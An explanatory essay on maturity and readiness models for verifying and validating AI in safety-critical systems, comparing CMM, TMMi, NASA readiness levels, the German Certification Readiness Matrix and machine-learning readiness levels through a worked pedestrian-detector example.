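# Maturity models for verifying and validating AI in safety-critical systems, and who is responsible for what

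## What maturity models measure, and why AI is hard to verify

A maturity model is an ordered set of levels, each with its own criteria, for grading how far something has developed. Quality managers devised the format for companies in the 1970s, and software engineers adopted it in the 1980s. Engineers, auditors and standards bodies have since proposed versions for artificial intelligence (AI), including AI in cars, aircraft, medicine and industrial plants, where a wrong output can injure or kill.

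A maturity grade can apply to a carmaker's development department, a sensor technology, a test method or the file of evidence behind a single product. Any one of these can have a high grade while the others have low ones, so a grade is of little use unless the reader knows what was graded. Most of the models relate, directly or indirectly, to two activities that engineers call verification and validation.

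### Verification and validation

Verification is confirming, through objective evidence, that a system fulfils its specified requirements. This definition comes from the international standards and appears in SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers. Validation is checking that the system does what its users need in its real conditions of use. Engineers tend to remember the difference by two questions that Barry Boehm posed in 1984 and that the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

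Suppose a manufacturer wants a car that brakes by itself when somebody steps into its path. A camera behind the windscreen sends pictures to a detector, the detector marks any pedestrians, and a controller applies the brakes if a collision looks imminent. The detector is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on labelled pictures instead of rules a programmer wrote. The manufacturer also states an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system must work, such as dry urban roads in daylight at up to 50 km/h. One requirement might be that the detector finds at least 99.5 per cent of pedestrians, standing or walking, at distances between 10 and 60 metres.

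To verify that requirement, the test team collects pictures of pedestrians at those distances, runs the detector and calculates the share of pedestrians it finds. To validate the system, the team has to find out whether the car avoids hitting people on real streets. A wheelchair user neither stands nor walks, so the detector could miss every wheelchair user and still meet the requirement. Conversely, a detector that finds only 99.3 per cent of pedestrians fails verification, but the car may still stop in time if the detector misses people only in single pictures from a stream of thirty a second.

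NASA treats verification and validation as separate processes in its systems engineering handbook, and describes verification as proof that a product conforms to its requirements. It advises engineers to start validation early, while a change of direction is still affordable, and to repeat it in every phase of development, using models where no finished product exists yet. Accounting for wheelchair users, for example, costs least when the requirement is being written.

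A real project comes close to this imaginary one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs in an industry-grade simulator. It includes the system's complete safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper draws on ISO 21448, a car safety standard that was then in draft. The older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken cable or a crashed processor, while ISO 21448 deals with harm that arises although nothing has broken. This includes harm caused when a detector overlooks a wheelchair user, because the detector is doing what its training made it do.

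Under ISO 21448, developers first verify that the system meets its requirements in the hazardous scenarios they already know. They then validate it by searching for unknown hazardous scenarios and adding any they find to the known list. Finally, they estimate how likely a car is to meet a dangerous scenario they have not found. More testing can lower this estimate, but never to zero. If the remaining risk is too large, they change the function and repeat the process.

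### What a learned component changes

A programmer writing a brake controller can work from a full description of how much pressure to apply at each speed and distance. Nobody can describe a pedestrian that completely in terms of pixels, which is why the manufacturer uses machine learning. The manufacturer can specify a target rate and an operational design domain, but the working definition of a pedestrian is in the labelled pictures. A gap in the pictures is therefore a gap in the specification, and no reviewer will find it by reading a document. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a University of York procedure in which developers derive data requirements from the safety requirements and check each data set against them. This helps, but someone still has to think of including pedestrians in wheelchairs.

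Exhaustive testing is impossible. A colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 brightness levels for each of three colours, has 256<sup>921,600</sup> possible values, a number more than two million digits long. Nearly all of those pictures are noise, but many are still meaningful. Ten factors, such as the height of the sun, the pedestrian's clothing and the clutter in the background, with five settings each, give almost ten million combinations.

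Testers therefore sample, and ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers, included risk-based and statistical methods in the 2026 version of its course on testing AI. If a detector gets through *n* independent encounters without a miss, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its true miss rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about three thousand encounters without a miss, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. The encounters also have to resemble those the car will meet on the road, and they have to be independent, so thirty pictures of the same pedestrian in the same second do not count as thirty trials.

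AI is also hard to verify because its behaviour depends on its training data. An engineer who changes one function in ordinary code can usually trace what else relies on it. When developers add five thousand pictures of wheelchair users and retrain the detector, every parameter may shift, and it may get worse at recognising children. The earlier test results apply only to the detector before retraining. Test pictures that leak into training also undermine the evidence, because the detector may do well on them from familiarity, so AMLAS requires verification data that has had no influence on training. Borg and colleagues warn that using simulated pictures particularly limits how far anyone can trust the negative examples, which are the pictures with no pedestrian in them. A simulator contains only the objects somebody has modelled, and may leave out the statues, posters and shop-window dummies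 found on real streets.

The last difficulty is that the detector's internals are hard to read. A reviewer can read the controller's code to see why it braked, but cannot yet work out the detector's decisions by reading the millions of numbers it consists of. The models in SMIRK provide no explanations for their outputs, and Borg and colleagues point out that the assessor of the safety case is the person who would want them. Without explanations, the assessor has to judge mainly by the behaviour of the whole car, because many safety violations do not show up in tests of the detector alone.

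### From Crosby's grid to readiness levels

The first maturity models addressed a different problem, that of companies that could not deliver what they promised. In *Quality is Free* (1979), the American quality manager Philip Crosby set out a grid of five stages through which a company comes to take quality seriously, from "uncertainty" to "certainty". Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM, working under Watts Humphrey, adapted the idea to software. In 1986 Humphrey took it to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which the US government had asked for a way to judge its software contractors. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) gave the resulting model the form that later ones copied.

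| Level | Name | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Improvises; success depends on particular people |
| 2 | Repeatable | Plans and tracks projects well enough to repeat earlier successes on similar work |
| 3 | Defined | Documents one standard process, which every project tailors to its needs |
| 4 | Managed | Measures process and product quality and keeps variation within limits |
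| 5 | Optimizing | Uses the measurements to prevent defects and to try out improvements |

The scale is ordinal, so level 4 is above level 2 but not necessarily twice as good, and an average of several levels has no clear meaning. Paulk and colleagues distinguish a process's capability, the range of results one can expect from it, from its performance, the results a project actually gets. The level describes capability. They concede that level 1 organisations frequently develop products that work, though late and over budget, and they note that users too often mistook an early questionnaire for the model itself. Moving from level 1 to level 2 can take several years, and each later step takes about two years.

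The model's successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), is still in use, and the CMMI Institute now starts its scale at level 0, for organisations whose work may not get finished at all. The institute launched an extension for AI in July 2026. Salivio (2026), in *CMMI launches AI maturity model for governance teams*, reported that it is aimed at governance, risk, compliance and security staff. The extension assesses the organisation, and CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM Executive Summary* (2026) refers to "organizational AI maturity and performance outcomes". *CMMI Institute launches new CMMI AI Maturity Model to strengthen AI governance*, published by the institute's parent body, ISACA, lists return on investment and stakeholder trust among the benefits. A carmaker could do well on this model without anyone having measured how often its detector misses people.

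Testing got its own maturity model in 1996, when Ilene Burnstein and colleagues at the Illinois Institute of Technology published the Testing Maturity Model. The Test Maturity Model integration (TMMi), maintained by a non-profit foundation, has since replaced it. AgileConnection's *Test Process Improvement with the TMMi® Model* lists the five levels of an earlier version as Initial, Managed, Defined, Management and Measurement, and Optimization, which closely resemble those of the 1993 model. Version 2.0 came out in 2026. It is about 30 per cent shorter and has new guidance on where AI can help testers, according to *TMMi® Test Maturity Model Integration Professional (TMMi-P) v2.0*, a page from iSQI, one of the scheme's exam providers. The syllabus for version 2.0 also covers testing AI-based systems and explains why nobody should use the model as a checklist.

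TMMi Foundation's *Model Aims and Objectives* cites a worldwide survey in which 88 per cent of users saw benefits in effectiveness or product quality and 77 per cent in efficiency. The respondents had chosen the model, the survey was conducted on behalf of its owner, and there was no comparison group. The results give some reason to think that TMMi helps test departments, but they are very weak evidence about the safety of anything those departments tested.

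Technology readiness levels originated separately at NASA headquarters, which first described them in the 1980s to show how far a technology had come from idea to proven use. *Appendix VIII*, from the US government's audit office (GAO), summarises the nine levels, from research on the basic concept at level 1, through laboratory demonstrations around level 4, to successful operation in the intended environment at level 9. In NASA's software version, which the National Academies reprint, developers have completed verification and validation by level 8, and level 9 requires success in an actual mission.

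According to NASA, assessors determine a system's readiness level by establishing what somebody has demonstrated and under what conditions. Two rules matter a good deal for AI. First, a system is only as ready as its least ready part, so a braking system with a proven camera and brakes but a detector at level 4 is at level 4. Second, a system at level 9 falls back to level 5, at least at first, when it moves to a new architecture and environment. Assessors may settle on 6 or 7 if the new setting turns out to be close enough to the old one. For example, a detector with years of service in Seville would lose its level 9 if it were moved to Tromsø for the winter. Researchers have since adapted the scale to machine learning.

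### Four things a grade can describe

The Capability Maturity Model, TMMi and Automotive SPICE all grade an organisation's process. Carmakers use Automotive SPICE to grade how reliably their suppliers carry out each defined process. A buyer of the pedestrian detector could use such a grade to judge whether the supplier reviews its requirements, controls its data and tests to a plan. A good grade is a reason to expect decent work, but it applies to the supplier rather than to the detector.

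Readiness levels describe the maturity of a technology as a whole. Camera-based pedestrian detection might be at level 9 because thousands of cars use it, even if one firm's newly trained detector has never been used outside the laboratory. NASA warns engineers against relying on a reused product's "pedigree" from its original application, and asks them to verify and validate it again for the new one.

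One can also grade the audit methods themselves, by how well anyone can currently check a given property of a given kind of AI. If the methods for checking a property are poor, even the most disciplined supplier cannot produce good evidence about it. Borg and colleagues limit themselves to testing because, for neural networks like theirs, they consider it substantially more mature than formal verification, which uses mathematical proof. More resources for testers are becoming available. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) gives them an international specification, and ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) has sections on quality characteristics and acceptance criteria for AI.

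A pedestrian would care about the strength of the evidence for a specific version of a detector in a specific operational design domain. The AMLAS procedure calls for 34 items of evidence, and SMIRK needed a large safety case even though its designers had kept its operational design domain as small as they could. That safety case covers a system in a simulator, and anyone who wanted to put SMIRK on a road in the rain would have to redo much of the case.

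### High stakes and low maturity

Safety engineers also use criticality levels, which are not measures of maturity. A criticality level reflects the harm a failure could do and determines how much checking the makers must do. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 sort hazards into classes A to D according to how badly someone could get hurt, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could still avert the harm.

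Suppose a six-person start-up trained the pedestrian detector last week. They have no written process, they have tested the detector only on recorded images, the methods for auditing it are incomplete, and their evidence fits in one spreadsheet. The product is immature on all four counts, but its criticality is high from the first day because a pedestrian it misses could be killed. Ten years of good work could raise every maturity grade, but the criticality would stay the same unless the designers changed what the system does, for instance by fitting it to a vehicle that never exceeds walking pace. A mature product can also have very low criticality, as with a program that sorts holiday photographs by the faces in them.

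The two scales are easy to confuse because both use small numbers or letters. "Level 4" can mean high maturity or high danger, and a buyer who confuses the two will either trust an untested product or think a harmless one dangerous.

### Who assigns the grade

In a first-party assessment, the maker assesses itself; the start-up might score its own detector. In a second-party assessment, the customer assesses the maker; a carmaker might send engineers to inspect the start-up before signing a contract. In a third-party assessment, a body independent of both, such as a test agency, examines the product. The Software Engineering Institute provided for the first two kinds from early on. Paulk and colleagues distinguish a "software process assessment", which helps an organisation find its own weaknesses and win support for fixing them, from a "software capability evaluation", which helps a buyer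 identify qualified contractors.

TMMi offers third-party assessment. TMMi Foundation's *Frequently asked questions* distinguishes formal from informal assessments. Only formal assessments require assessors to corroborate what they hear from different sources, and only they can produce a rating. Companies accredited by the foundation carry out formal assessments, and the foundation certifies the organisations that pass. Individuals with no tie to an accredited assessment method can act as "independent assessors", but they may perform only informal assessments.

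## The German matrix that scores how auditable AI is

A test agency can certify a pedestrian detector as robust only if somebody knows how to check robustness. In May 2022 three German organisations proposed the Certification Readiness Matrix to score that knowledge. They were the Federal Office for Information Security, the TÜV-Verband (an association of technical inspection companies that sell audits) and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), a research institute in Berlin. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus et al., 2022) presents the matrix as a tool for monitoring progress in AI auditing.

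The European Union's AI Act was then a draft with very general requirements for high-risk AI, and the authors expected it to apply within two to three years. By then, auditors would need workable methods for every requirement, but many of those methods were still research topics. A regularly updated overview would show where research was most needed. The authors considered only neural networks and technical properties that can be assessed objectively, so they left out bias, data privacy and human oversight. In a footnote, they call the matrix a "conceptual heuristic" and say it is not meant to be a certification scheme.

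### What the matrix scores

The rows cover an AI system's life cycle (planning, data collection, training, evaluation, and deployment and operation) and its embedding in an organisation, a use case and the physical world. The seven columns are properties that an auditor might want to check. The right-hand column of the table below applies them to the pedestrian detector.

| Column | What it covers | A question about the detector |
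|---|---|---|
| Security | Resistance to attacks, including attacks specific to AI | Can a printed pattern on a coat hide the person wearing it? |
| Safety | Protection of people, organisations and property from harm | Does the car avoid hitting people? |
| Performance | Results on the relevant metrics | What share of pedestrians does it find? |
| Robustness | Coping with natural variation, including situations absent from training | Does it still work in heavy rain? |
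| Interpretability and explainability | Whether people can understand how the system decides | What in the picture made it report a pedestrian? |
| Traceability | Documentation and logs of design decisions, data, training and operation | Who labelled this picture, and when? |
| Risk management | Finding, ranking and reducing risks | Did anyone consider wheelchair users? |

The scheme's security category includes adversarial robustness, the ability to keep giving correct outputs when somebody deliberately alters the inputs to cause errors. The robustness column instead covers rain, dusk and unusual clothing. Berghoff and colleagues concede that the columns partly overlap and that the properties could be grouped differently.

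Each cell gets a score from 0 (no auditability) to 10 (full auditability). A 9 for traceability during data collection, for example, would mean that auditors have good ways to establish where training images came from, even if a particular start-up doesn't know where it got its own.

*Towards Secure AI Systems*, which von Twickel (2023) presented for the German security office, describes an audit that shows why this distinction matters. The audited system was a traffic sign assistant, which cuts signs out of camera pictures and classifies them with more than 99 per cent accuracy under standard conditions. The auditors required 90 per cent accuracy in heavy rain, but the assistant classified only 2,031 of 2,580 pictures correctly, or 78.7 per cent. They also required 90 per cent under projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the model's error, and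 accuracy fell to 21.4 per cent. Although the assistant failed both tests, the audit method can still score fairly high because the tests gave definite results on properties that matter.

A pass would have been harder to interpret, because a classifier that withstands one attack may fail against another, and the 90 per cent threshold itself needs justification. The same audit passed the assistant on explainability because a heat map showed that its decisions depended on the figures, colours and shapes of the signs. That verdict depends on how far heat maps can be trusted. An audit method's score should reflect how much a pass proves as well as how reliably the method catches failures.

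### How the authors filled in the example

The published example is based on a one-day workshop in Berlin in October 2021. Ten speakers discussed research, industrial projects and standards, including work on camera systems for cars, a skin cancer app and biometric identification. Berghoff and colleagues then designed the grid, used the talks to score individual applications, and kept the highest score in each cell to show what was already possible in principle.

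No talk covered all seven properties, but the speakers had not seen the grid, and nobody had asked them to cover as many properties as they could. A chart in the paper marks which cells each talk covered well, partly or not at all. Some talks were not about an application in the ordinary sense. One discussed the risk classes in the draft AI Act, a topic that is hard to give an audit score.

The authors had no scoring criteria, so they relied on what they call intuition, based on their experience and technical knowledge. They warn readers not to overrate the scores. They also withheld the scores for individual talks "to avoid possible misunderstandings", so nobody else can recalculate the result or find out which talk determined a given cell.

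The scoring was also not fully independent, because the people who presented the work helped write the paper that scored it. The German security office says that its own experts, those of its two partners and all the speakers wrote up the workshops jointly. The paper does not explain who set which score or how disagreements were settled. In product-assessment terms, this is closer to a first-party assessment than to a third-party one.

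### What a maximum hides

The choice of the maximum affects the results considerably. The invented scores below show how well auditors might be able to check four properties of three applications during the evaluation phase.

| Property | Pedestrian detector | Skin cancer app | Border face scanner | Maximum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
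| Performance | 5 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Robustness | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Robustness looks almost as auditable as traceability when judged by maximum scores, but it is well behind on average, and the minimum score means auditors can hardly check it at all. The maximum scores also don't describe any real application, because they combine the skin cancer app's traceability and interpretability with the face scanner's performance and robustness. The maximums of 8, 9, 7 and 6 would mislead a carmaker about how well an auditor could check a pedestrian detector, which scores 7, 5, 2 and 1.

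The maximum does make sense on an ordinal scale, unlike an average. It also suits the authors' question, because if one team has found a good way to audit robustness, the method exists and others may be able to adapt it.

Taking the maximum is much less suited to the other aim, tracking progress over time. An additional talk can raise a cell's maximum but never lower it, so a matrix based on twenty talks will tend to look better than one based on ten even if no method has improved. Errors of judgement also inflate the maximum more as talks are added. Suppose ten applications all deserve a 5 in some cell, and their scores follow a bell curve around 5 with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the ten will be about 6.5 on average. With only two applications, it will be about 5.6. Popular topics would then score higher than neglected ones just because more people talked about them.

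One of the talks shows how misleading a maximum score could be. Researchers from Vienna and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a lane-keeping system whose control network has just 19 artificial neurons. Conventional image-processing networks reduce the camera picture to 32 values, which the small network uses to decide whether to steer left or right. The researchers could work out what each of its neurons contributed to a driving decision, which according to the talk is impossible with larger models. If the interpretability score came from this system, it would reflect how well people can interpret 19 neurons, while a pedestrian detector has millions of parameters.

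The researchers made their system easier to audit by changing the system, without changing the audit methods. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines auditability as the characteristics, processes and design features of an AI system that make auditing possible, including access to its data and decisions. By that definition, a start-up can make its system more auditable by keeping better records. Berghoff and colleagues are mainly interested in whether suitable audit methods exist, but an "auditability" score can rise because the system changed or because the methods improved, and a single number does not show which.

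For a decision about one product, using the lowest score is usually safer. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a scheme in which assessors give each stage of a system's life cycle one of four ratings, from inadequate access for an evaluation up to compliance with best practice. The overall rating is that of the weakest stage. NASA likewise rates a system's readiness by its least ready part. An assessor can combine the two rules by scoring each cell on the best method that works for this particular detector and then taking the lowest cell score.

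### High and low columns

Traceability, risk management and parts of performance scored highest. Berghoff and colleagues explain that auditors can largely adapt what they already do for other software in these areas. An auditor who knows how to check version histories and risk registers can extend those checks to data sets and trained models.

The talk on AI service providers supports this explanation but also shows its limits. It presented Microsoft's maturity model for how a company develops, releases and retrains its models. Such a process directly addresses only traceability and risk management. It can help with security, robustness or explainability if a company writes acceptance criteria for them into the process, but somebody first has to know what the criteria should be. According to the talk, companies also still lacked guidance on exactly which results to document and in how much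 detail.

Security, safety, robustness and interpretability scored low. The authors considered these the most technically demanding areas and thought breakthroughs that would allow full auditability were unlikely in the near future. Several talks gave reasons. The speaker on camera systems reported that there was no generally agreed procedure for assessing the robustness of neural networks, and that worst-case definitions might be too conservative. Another speaker explained that a biometric scanner can have a very low false acceptance rate and protection against spoofing yet still be open to attacks on its underlying model, because existing standards did not fully cover such attacks. TÜV AUSTRIA's audit catalogue, presented in another talk, could at that time be used to certify only low-risk applications of supervised learning.

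This broad division is more credible than any single score, because it reflects a plausible difference between familiar paperwork and unsolved technical problems, and it would hold even if most scores were off by a point or two. It is also a problem for safety-critical products. The properties that auditors could check best were mostly those least related to whether the car hits someone, so a detector could have excellent documentation and still perform poorly in the rain.

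### The scoring rules that never appeared

Berghoff and colleagues planned to write scoring requirements for every cell within a year, by May 2023, and to update the matrix afterwards. In June 2023 von Twickel showed the matrix at a conference of the EU's cybersecurity agency. He still cited the 2022 paper and included no scoring requirements. In his slides, he treated the conditions of the use case and the pace of research as two further dimensions, to be captured by comparing several matrices. He also listed a catalogue of requirements adaptable to any use case as unfinished work, and announced a workshop on generative AI for that November.

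The scoring rules for the matrix do not appear to have been published. Seven web searches, one of them in German, and a search of a preprint server found neither the rules nor a third joint paper. The search terms were the name of the matrix, the three organisations, von Twickel and the workshop series, and the searches did not cover news. In August 2026, Fraunhofer HHI's *Auditing and Certification of AI Systems* listed only the joint papers of 2021 and 2022 and still described the matrix as an "initial concept". The organisations may have unpublished drafts, but these would not help an outside auditor.

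The German security office has meanwhile produced criteria catalogues for AI in finance and for generative AI in public administration, described in *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* by the security consultancy usd. Judging by their titles, the catalogues list what to check in a system but do not score how good the checks are. The same source notes that the AI Act came into force in August 2024 and its rules on notified bodies, the organisations that EU states designate to assess products, have applied since August 2025. The matrix was supposed to guide research until the Act took effect, but no update had been published by August 2024.

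The size of the job may be part of the reason. Even six rows would give 42 cells, and each would need criteria that different assessors would apply in the same way. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) shows, for AI that controls physical machinery, that written rules are feasible for a narrower purpose. Its assessors score five dimensions of an organisation's practice from 0 to 4, and 17 rules convert those scores into one of five maturity levels. An organisation cannot reach the fourth level without sufficient scores for monitoring and improvement, and unresolved failures to meet requirements cap its level. It also learns which score or rule is holding it back. The matrix could not simply reuse these rules, because they grade practice and not audit methods.

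### Could levels of evidence fill the gap?

*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) comes closer to providing what the matrix lacks. It ranks methods of checking AI by the strength of the evidence they produce, much as medical researchers rank a controlled trial above a case report. It uses separate scales for internal and external validity. Internal validity, which it links to verification, is the extent to which a model's behaviour can be attributed to its intended design rather than a confounding factor. External validity, which it links to validation, is the extent to which the behaviour carries over to other settings. The examples in the table are illustrations and don't come from the paper.

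| Level | Kind of evidence | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | Standard metrics on a particular data set | Share of pedestrians found in the test pictures |
| I2 | Checks that data, model and objectives agree throughout development | Comparison of each data set with its requirements |
| I3 | Formal or structural analysis of the model's internal logic | Proof that slight changes in brightness cannot hide a pedestrian |
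| I4 | Combined evidence on performance, robustness, bias and uncertainty | Joint analysis of whom it misses, why, and how sure it was |
| E1 | Simulation or synthetic data | Runs in a driving simulator |
| E2 | Public benchmarks | Score on a published set of street scenes |
| E3 | Trials in realistic conditions | Pilot on selected city streets |
| E4 | Tests that connect internal mechanisms to real-world results | Tracing missed wheelchair users to features the model ignores |
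| E5 | Monitoring in operation over time | Two years of incident reports from cars in use |

The same method can score differently on the two scales. Maghool and Ceravolo place comparisons with a control group at I4, because these isolate the AI system's effects, but only at E1 to E2, because the setting is still experimental. They place long-term studies at I2 and E5.

An assessor could apply these levels to the matrix by scoring each cell on the strongest evidence that any available method can produce for it. This would improve on intuition, because an assessor who gave robustness a high score would have to name a method and the kind of evidence it yields, and somebody else could object. The levels fit performance and robustness reasonably well, since they already include accuracy, stress tests and drift.

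They fit the other columns less well. Maghool and Ceravolo designed their framework to verify bias, which Berghoff and colleagues had explicitly left out. Maghool and Ceravolo's framework contains little on deliberate attacks. A ranking of evidence about a model's behaviour is also of limited use for deciding whether auditors can check a company's risk management.

Turning the levels into a number from 0 to 10 would also lose information, and Maghool and Ceravolo offer no rule for doing so. If an assessor added the two levels, a detector with thorough internal evidence but only simulator runs (I4 and E1) would get 5, and so would one with a bare accuracy figure and a detailed real-world audit (I1 and E4). These detectors leave different doubts, and a carmaker would need to know which applied. It would be better to print both levels in the cell.

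The order of the levels also raises problems. E4 depends mainly on access to the model's internals, while E3 depends on realism, so a well-run street pilot ranks below an audit that uses heat maps. That order seems wrong for a braking system. E5 requires a system already in use, so a detector could reach the top level only after pedestrians had been exposed to it. A regulator could therefore require E5 evidence for a system to stay on the market, but not to enter it.

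Maghool and Ceravolo call their hierarchy a first attempt, and parts of it are inconsistent. They mention a level I5 that is not in their table. They describe I1 and I2 as lacking integration across the life cycle, but the table defines I2 by that integration. They also place comparisons of error rates between groups at I1 when done in isolation and at I4 when done across subpopulations and data sets, so an assessor cannot tell the level from the name of the method.

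The levels also don't measure quality. A set of a hundred pictures taken in the rain and a set of a hundred thousand could both count as I1. A workable rule for a 7 in the robustness column might therefore require a published test procedure and proof that two auditors who apply it separately reach the same verdict. It should also require road data showing that detectors that pass miss fewer people in the rain than detectors that fail.

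## Readiness levels for machine-learning systems

The Certification Readiness Matrix scores methods of checking. The start-up's engineers have a more immediate need to know how far their own detector is from being fit for a car. NASA's technology readiness levels rate the readiness of spacecraft parts, but they have no criteria for training data. Lavin and Renard (2020) proposed a version for machine learning in a short workshop paper, *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) expanded it with examples, and the final version appeared under the same title in *Nature Communications* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022). The team, which included staff of Spotify, Nvidia and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, considered the full spacecraft process overkill for most software and wanted a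 leaner one.

### What a team must show at each level

A project climbs from level 0 to level 9 and has to pass a review at the end of each level.

| Level | Name | What the team must show | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First principles | A mathematically sound idea and a research plan | The head of the research team |
| 1 | Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on sample or synthetic data | Fellow researchers |
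| 2 | Proof of principle | Reproducible results in simulation or on benchmark data | No panel named; the research team decides whether to build a prototype |
| 3 | System development | Clean, documented prototype code with tests | Applied AI staff and engineers join |
| 4 | Proof of concept | Usefulness on real data from the intended application | Researchers, engineers, subject experts and product managers |
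| 5 | Capability | The model working as one module of a larger process | An interdisciplinary group, which checks that stakeholders agree |
| 6 | Application development | Product-quality code, robustness to altered inputs and new data sources, legal compliance | No panel named |
| 7 | Integration | The model working inside existing production systems, with tests for data and model | No panel named; quality assurance engineers have a key role from here on |
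| 8 | Mission-ready | The final form working under expected conditions | Representatives of all stakeholders |
| 9 | Deployment | Continuous monitoring of data and performance | Owners and other stakeholders, at regular intervals |

At level 1, a start-up developing automatic braking might run its detector on two hundred pictures of one street. The code can be rough, and Lavin and colleagues discourage full testing at this point because speed matters more. At level 4, synthetic pictures are no longer enough. At level 8, the detector might run in "shadow mode" in real cars, where it logs when it would have braked but does not control the brakes.

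At level 5, researchers hand the work over to product engineers, and managers commit substantial funding, so Lavin and colleagues want this level to be hard to pass. They complain that many teams take a ready-made model, adjust it to their own data and go straight to deployment, skipping levels 5 to 7.

NASA grants level 9, the top of both scales, for success in an actual mission, whereas here a system enters level 9 when the team deploys it and starts to monitor it, so a detector could be at level 9 on its first day in traffic. The reviewers are mostly insiders. Customers may take part in the later reviews, but no level requires review by a body independent of both maker and customer, so the grade amounts to a first-party assessment.

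### The readiness card

From level 0 onwards, the team keeps a running record called a TRL Card. It lists the owners and reviewers, the current level, and the versions of the code, model and data. It also includes what developers usually know but don't write down, such as assumptions, biases in the data and known failure cases.

Lavin and colleagues print an extract from a card for a program that helps pathologists examine brain tissue, at level 4. The entry for results gives an accuracy above 97 per cent on the five main types of brain cancer. Other entries state that the training images and the production images must come from exactly the same sensor, and that any change of imaging source means retraining the full model. A hospital with a different scanner could see from this card that the 97 per cent does not apply to it, which the bare number 4 would never reveal. (The card is at least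 partly a mock-up, since it names S. Wozniak and S. Jobs as product owner and reviewer.)

### Where verification and validation enter

Verification and validation first appear at level 2, where the researchers write a requirements document that lists the steps for verifying and validating each requirement. They must complete those steps by the level 5 review. At level 5 the team also drafts product requirements, which replace the research requirements at level 6. At level 8 the panel reviews every technical and product requirement along with the evidence for it.

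Lavin and colleagues define verification and validation by Boehm's questions but mostly treat "V&V" as one activity, so a team has to work out which evidence supports verification and which supports validation. For the start-up, counting missed pedestrians against the 99.5 per cent requirement is verification at any level. Validation begins in a limited way at level 4, with real data from the intended use, and becomes much more informative at level 8, with shadow running.

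Metamorphic testing, one of the methods recommended for level 7, checks how the outputs for related inputs compare. If a tester mirrors a street picture from left to right, the detector should find the same pedestrians on the opposite side. Nobody has to label the picture first, so the start-up could run this test on thousands of new scenes with little effort. The test would not reveal an error if the detector missed a wheelchair user in both versions.

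### Going back a level

Lavin and colleagues expect projects to move backwards, which they call a switchback. A discovery switchback happens when engineers find a technical gap, for example that the detector cannot handle a new lens, and return that component to research. In a review switchback, the panel sends a component back, often because money or priorities have changed. Embedded switchbacks are fixed routes in the process, from level 4 to level 2 and from level 9 to level 4. Any change to a deployed component also requires it to return to level 7 or earlier. After a switchback, the component must pass the review at each level again, so training it on more data is not enough.

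A project can start above the lowest level. According to the 2021 version, a team with an off-the-shelf recognition model could start at level 3 (Lavin and Renard had said level 4), but it may not skip any level after that. The 2022 version adds a warning against going back to a level the team never went through, because the team may not be equipped for that kind of research. If a start-up buys a model with a basic flaw, fixing it would mean working at such a level, so the start-up would have to go to the supplier or find another model.

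### The least ready part

Lavin and colleagues keep NASA's rule that a system's level is the lowest level among its parts. Suppose the start-up grades four parts of its pedestrian detector and counts each part as having reached a level once it passes that level's review.

| Part | Evidence so far | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Delivers labelled pictures from the intended streets into the production system; automated tests catch faulty data | 7 |
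| Model | Works as a module of the braking system in demonstrations; nobody has tested it on altered pictures or other cameras | 5 |
| Runtime software | Runs in its final form on the car's computer and has met every requirement | 8 |
| Monitoring | Tidy prototype that has only ever processed mock data | 3 |

The system's level is min(7, 5, 8, 3) = 3. An average would give 5.75, which would suggest that the product is nearly ready, but no car should carry a detector whose makers cannot tell when it starts to fail. The team can also use the minimum to decide what to work on next. Six months spent raising the model from 5 to 8 would leave the system at 3. If they raise the monitoring to 6 instead, the system rises to 5, and the model becomes the part with the lowest level.

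The result depends on how the system is divided into parts. If the start-up leaves monitoring off the list of parts, the same detector gets a 5, so an assessor should settle the list before anyone grades the parts.

Components that work well separately can also work badly together. Lavin and colleagues describe an app that recognises recyclable rubbish in photographs. Other projects had already validated most of its components, but combining them still caused many difficulties. If the first vision model got slightly worse, the effect might not be visible until an uncommon picture made the whole app fail. It is therefore safer to treat the lowest component level as an upper limit on the system's level. If four components are all at level 8, the system may be at level 8 too, but only tests of the assembled system can show that it is.

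### What the authors' own projects show

Besides the recycling app, the 2021 version covers visual inspection of brain tissue and metal surfaces, a particle physics simulator, medical diagnosis based on causal reasoning, and a network of cameras that watches the night sky for meteors.

The physicists had a simulator of about a million lines of code that was impractical to rewrite. Level 3 required the team to consider integration early, so they found a way to connect their model without changing the old code. On the metal inspection project, moving between sites upset the balance between false alarms and missed defects, and the team built a response into its automated release process. The meteor team had a new training technique that gave slightly higher scores, but sent it back to level 7 so that it would not delay everything else. After deployment, they had to watch for local sources of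 error, such as fireflies in Australia and New Zealand that the system misclassified as meteors.

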